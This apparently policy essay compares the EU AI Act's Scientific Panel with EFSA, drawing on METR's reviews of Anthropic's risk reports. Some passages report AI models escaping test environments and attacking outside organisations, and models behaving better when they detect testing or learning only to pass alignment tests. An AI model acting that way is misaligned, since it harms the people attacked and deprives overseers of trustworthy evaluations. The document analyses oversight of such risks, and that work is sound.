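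In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) criticised this rule before the Commission made its choice. Kai Zenner works for Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and took part in the negotiations on the Act. The Implementing Regulation needed the member states' approval, and by Zenner's account they used that power to press the Commission into accepting quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each provide an expert in advanced AI. Earlier EU expert groups had consisted of generalists, with mixed results. Zenner wanted researchers who had tested companies' advanced models from the outside, including people in their twenties and thirties.

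The official reason for the quotas is fair geographical representation. National authorities can call on the panel for help, and they may trust it more if it includes someone who knows their country's institutions. Quotas also prevent a few large countries from dominating. EFSA has no quotas, and a handful of countries supply most of its experts.

The Commission can make an exception and leave a country out if no applicant meets the criteria, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. According to the Commission's published list, all 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven have three. Only Liechtenstein has none. Eleven members come from other countries, one fewer than the maximum, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The quotas evidently did not keep out well-known researchers from abroad, but it is impossible to tell from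 a list of nationalities whether they kept out better-qualified Europeans.

### The panel's first six months

The European Commission announced the appointment of all 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The experts nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

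Serious incidents followed within weeks. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August, demanding information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

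The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It later asked for more. The panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

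The AI Office, not the panel acting under the one-third rule, started these requests, and the panel added to them. So far the panel has had influence mainly by cooperating with the office, which is quicker than the formal route but depends on the office's goodwill.

When the panel met on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither the Commission's account of that meeting nor its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions any alert or opinion.

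In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but that would be hard to claim for a commercial product. A more serious obstacle to applying the Act is its general exemption for testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during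 the companies' internal research. The panel can help to establish what went wrong and how likely it is to happen again, but whether the Act applies is a legal question.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with the panel's advice. In July, Stan put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people. In September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Both figures leave out the rest of the office, so it would be unfair to compare them directly with EFSA's total staff, but few people are available to check the companies' technical claims. Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it gives no number and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

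## Would the food-law division work for advanced AI?

EFSA and the AI Act's Scientific Panel both advise the European Commission, but EFSA is much more independent of it.

| | EFSA | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Separate EU agency | Advisory panel that the Commission set up under the AI Act |
| Who appoints the experts | EFSA's management board | The Commission |
| Who sets the agenda | The Commission, the Parliament, member states and EFSA itself | Mostly the Commission, though members can start alerts and other tasks |
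| Access to data | Companies must submit studies to get an authorisation | Through the AI Office, if a third of the members and the office agree |
| Staff | Its own | Supplied by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre |
| Publication | Opinions, including minority opinions | Opinions, unless they would reveal trade secrets or "strategic interests"; no rule for alerts |
| Manager's duty to answer | Must take the opinion into account, and give scientific reasons for rejecting its science | Must decide on an alert within two weeks; no stated duty to explain closing it |

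*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) compares food law with AI law, using EU meat inspection to explain risk-based regulation. Under this approach, authorities focus their effort where they see the most danger, for example by further examining an animal that shows signs of a risk. Fry then criticises the approach as a way of governing AI. The comparison covers how strictly to treat different risks but not who should assess them, so what EFSA's independence would mean for AI has to be inferred from the two laws and from experience with them.

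### The case for a separate assessor

The Commission wants Europe to have a competitive AI industry as well as safe AI, so a finding that a leading European model was dangerous would be awkward for it. So would a finding against an American model during trade talks. The BSE crisis showed the risk of letting advisers get too close to the officials they advise. Experts who did not depend on the Commission for their appointment and staff would have less reason to soften an unwelcome finding. The panel is too new for anyone to know how much pressure it will face.

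A separate assessor that published its findings would also give outsiders a record against which to judge decisions. Critics of the glyphosate renewal could quote EFSA's findings against the Commission. If the AI Office closed an alert without publishing it, critics could not quote it in the same way.

There is some direct evidence for the third argument, that someone should check what developers conclude about their own models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. One danger is that AI speeds up the development of better AI, which leaves less time to make each new model safe. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought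 this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions. From figures in the private version, it calculated that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

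The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses two as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's test is whether progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is a plausible cause. The speed of progress is a question for risk assessment, and what to do at the threshold is a question for risk management, but Anthropic answers both. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

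In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. An outside assessor can improve the reasoning behind a risk assessment even when it does not change the conclusion.

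Because METR is a private body, these reviews show the value of an outside check more clearly than the need for a public agency. The EU's own advisers want more public capacity. On 16 November, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission's news page called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The advisers say Europe must become better able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it, and they call for incident reporting and learning from near misses.

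The abstract calls for independence from developers but not from the Commission, so a larger and better-equipped AI Office could meet this requirement. The abstract also links evaluation capacity to "technological sovereignty", which is partly an industrial policy aim.

### Can anyone measure the risk?

EFSA could set a limit for aspartame because toxicologists broadly agree on how to measure a dose, estimate consumption and derive a safe daily intake. AI has no agreed equivalents. The dose might be a model's skill at hacking, and the exposure the number of people who can use it. But the harm also depends on the developer's safeguards and on whether defenders use the same model to repair their systems. A company can also change a model or its safeguards within weeks, whereas a sweetener stays the same molecule for decades. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better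 than in ordinary use.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in September that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Fry and the legal scholar Julia Black go further, arguing that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm.

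Weak methods don't justify letting the decision-maker produce the estimate, though they are a reason to distrust any single number. METR's work on acceleration shows what a careful assessor can do until the methods improve. In its main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In the Red Book's terms, this assumption is an inference option. METR stated it and showed how much it affected the result, as the Red Book's committee had wanted toxicologists to do.

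However, METR was measuring the speed of progress, which is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. An AI assessor would often have to report a very wide range or say that no estimate was possible. Managers could still act, since food law allows provisional measures where harm is possible and the science is uncertain, but they could not rely on the assessment as heavily as the Commission did over glyphosate. Experts would also often disagree, as they did over bisphenol A even with established methods. Cotra worries that it is premature to talk about auditing companies while they make few structured claims that an outsider could verify. If she is right, a new assessor would spend much of its early time developing methods, and permanent staff would be better placed to do that than part-time panel members.

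### Rights and value choices

Contested values also make some harms hard to measure. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) studied the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, focusing on systems that make or inform decisions about people. They argue that risks to dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good involve "normative ambiguity", meaning that people legitimately disagree about what these values mean and which interpretation should count.

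Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A recruitment system that selects every qualified applicant and nobody else gives qualified men and women the same chance, but it selects 50 per cent of the men and only 30 per cent of the women. A statistician can measure both results but has no special authority to say which is the right measure of fairness.

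More such choices come later, when someone has to decide how to combine different harms into one score, how to balance conflicting values, and how much risk is acceptable. Existing law gives limited help because legislators often wrote it for judges who review particular cases afterwards, and such rules are hard to turn into general standards in advance. Orwat and colleagues found that the proposed Act distributed these choices among different actors. For example, most providers of high-risk systems would assess themselves. The researchers call for scientific and political debate because the choices might otherwise lack democratic legitimacy.

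This is a serious objection to asking scientists whether a model is "fair", but it is also an argument for separating the two jobs. The legislator or the AI Office could choose the definition of fairness, and the panel could measure how a model performs under it. The choice would have to come before the measurements, because otherwise the office could wait for the results and pick whichever definition suited it.

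Food law offers little guidance on assessing risks to dignity or fairness. EFSA does not assess them, and risk managers consider ethical concerns among the "other legitimate factors" in a food decision. The food model therefore suits risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons better than discrimination or manipulation. The Commission says the panel plans to work on both kinds of risk.

### Who holds the evidence?

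EFSA also depends on companies' studies, but it can require them because a company needs authorisation before it can sell a new sweetener. An AI developer doesn't need authorisation to release a model.

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. By Brinsa's account, this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered, but readers had to trust its judgement.

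Anthropic had still more control over an earlier review by three METR researchers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But such a veto weakens even favourable reviews, because the public cannot know whether a company has suppressed others.

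The terms for outside evaluators have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but the company still decides which evaluators get access.

The AI Office is working on its own standards. In July, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The system could make private evaluations more reliable, but it is closer to approving laboratories than to creating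 an AI equivalent of EFSA, because the evaluators would still supply evidence for the developer's own assessment.

A public assessor could get better access to evidence if a new law let it demand that evidence directly, as the AI Office can. Secrecy would remain a problem, but the assessor could follow the food-law rule that conclusions about foreseeable harm to health cannot be confidential. It could also, like METR, mark where its conclusions rest on evidence it cannot disclose.

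### Time and people

EFSA has taken nearly two years on average to assess a food additive, and many AI models would be obsolete by then. The August report covered models as of mid-July, and even METR's review of it came out almost four months after that date.

Assessment doesn't always have to be this slow. EFSA answers urgent requests much faster. An AI assessor could publish a provisional opinion and revise it later, and could study models while the developer is still using them internally, as METR did.

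The shortage of experts is a harder problem. The AI Office's safety unit is already small, and few specialists can evaluate the most capable models. A new agency would recruit from the same small group, but the office would still need some of them to understand the agency's opinions, as the Red Book warned about a separate body in the United States. In the short term, separation could leave the EU with two weak teams instead of one adequate team. This seems the best reason to hesitate over creating a new agency now, though it would be a weaker reason if governments paid for more staff.

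### A worked case: the risk of a cyberattack

Suppose that a company releases a model with strong hacking skills. The panel defines a serious attack as one that shuts down a hospital, power supplier or similar service for at least a day. All the figures here are invented. The panel estimates that criminal groups make 100 serious attempts a year in the EU and succeed in 10 per cent of them. With the model's help, it thinks they would succeed in 10.5 to 14 per cent:

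Without the model: 100 × 10% = 10 attacks a year

With the model: 100 × 10.5% to 14% = 10.5 to 14 attacks a year

Added risk: 0.5 to 4 attacks a year

The range is wide because the panel does not know how well results from a test network carry over to real, defended networks. Two members disagree with the majority because they expect the model to attract new criminals, who would make another 20 attempts a year. At a success rate of 14 per cent, there would be 16.8 successful attacks a year, an increase of 6.8. Under EFSA's rules, this minority view would be public.

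The AI Office considers whether to restrict the model's hacking functions to approved security firms, order eight weeks of further testing, or take no action. The panel can estimate how each option would affect the risk, but it cannot say which is worth its drawbacks.

| Statement | Whose is it? |
|---|---|
| The model would add 0.5 to 4 serious attacks a year | Panel |
| The upper figure assumes that test results carry over fully to real networks | Panel |
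| Restriction would reduce the addition to between 0.1 and 1 | Panel |
| Further tests would probably narrow the range | Panel |
| Four more attacks a year would be too many | AI Office |
| Small firms can reasonably bear the loss of a useful security tool | AI Office |
| The model may stay on the market during the tests | AI Office |

Ordering more tests is partly a scientific decision and partly a decision to accept risk. If the model stayed available, the expected number of additional attacks over the eight weeks would be about 0.08 to 0.6. The office would have to decide whether better information was worth that risk.

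The panel and the office could each end up doing the other's job. If the panel wrote only that the model was "unsafe for release", it would be deciding how much risk the public should accept. If the office closed the alert because the risk was "negligible", it would be replacing the panel's estimate with its own, and should have to explain the science. It could instead accept the estimate and say that the model's benefits to defenders outweighed as many as four more attacks. Many people would reject that judgement, but they could see what risk the office had accepted and why.

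### Four ways to organise the work

The present arrangement is fast, as the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic showed, and close contact helps experts learn what the office needs to know. It works well as long as the office welcomes the advice, but the panel has little protection if its relationship with the office breaks down.

The smallest change would be to require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation, the office must already give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's data or a national authority's request for the panel's help. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on its decisions about the panel's data requests. The Commission could probably extend both duties to closed alerts by amending that regulation, with the member states' approval. The office could leave out details that would help attackers.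 This change would make it riskier for the office to ignore a well-argued alert, though it would not make the panel more independent.

Another weakness is that the AI Office acts on the panel's advice and also helps run its secretariat, which manages the experts' conflicts of interest. The simplest way to move the secretariat out of the office would be to leave the Joint Research Centre in sole charge of it. Because the centre does not enforce the AI Act, this would give the panel some distance from the people who act on its advice. But the centre is also part of the Commission, which would still appoint the panel's members.

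A separate agency would come closest to EFSA. It could appoint its own experts, choose its own subjects and demand evidence directly, if the law gave it those powers. Setting it up would take new legislation, a budget and several years. EFSA was still small three years after the Commission announced its overhaul of food law. An agency would be most useful if AI risks became easier to measure and the AI Office proved unwilling to act on inconvenient findings.

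The assessor could also be international. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Food safety already has an international committee, JECFA, which assesses additives while governments decide what to allow. A similar body for AI could spare each country from building its own full team, but it would need access to models that their developers, and perhaps their home governments, would rather keep secret.
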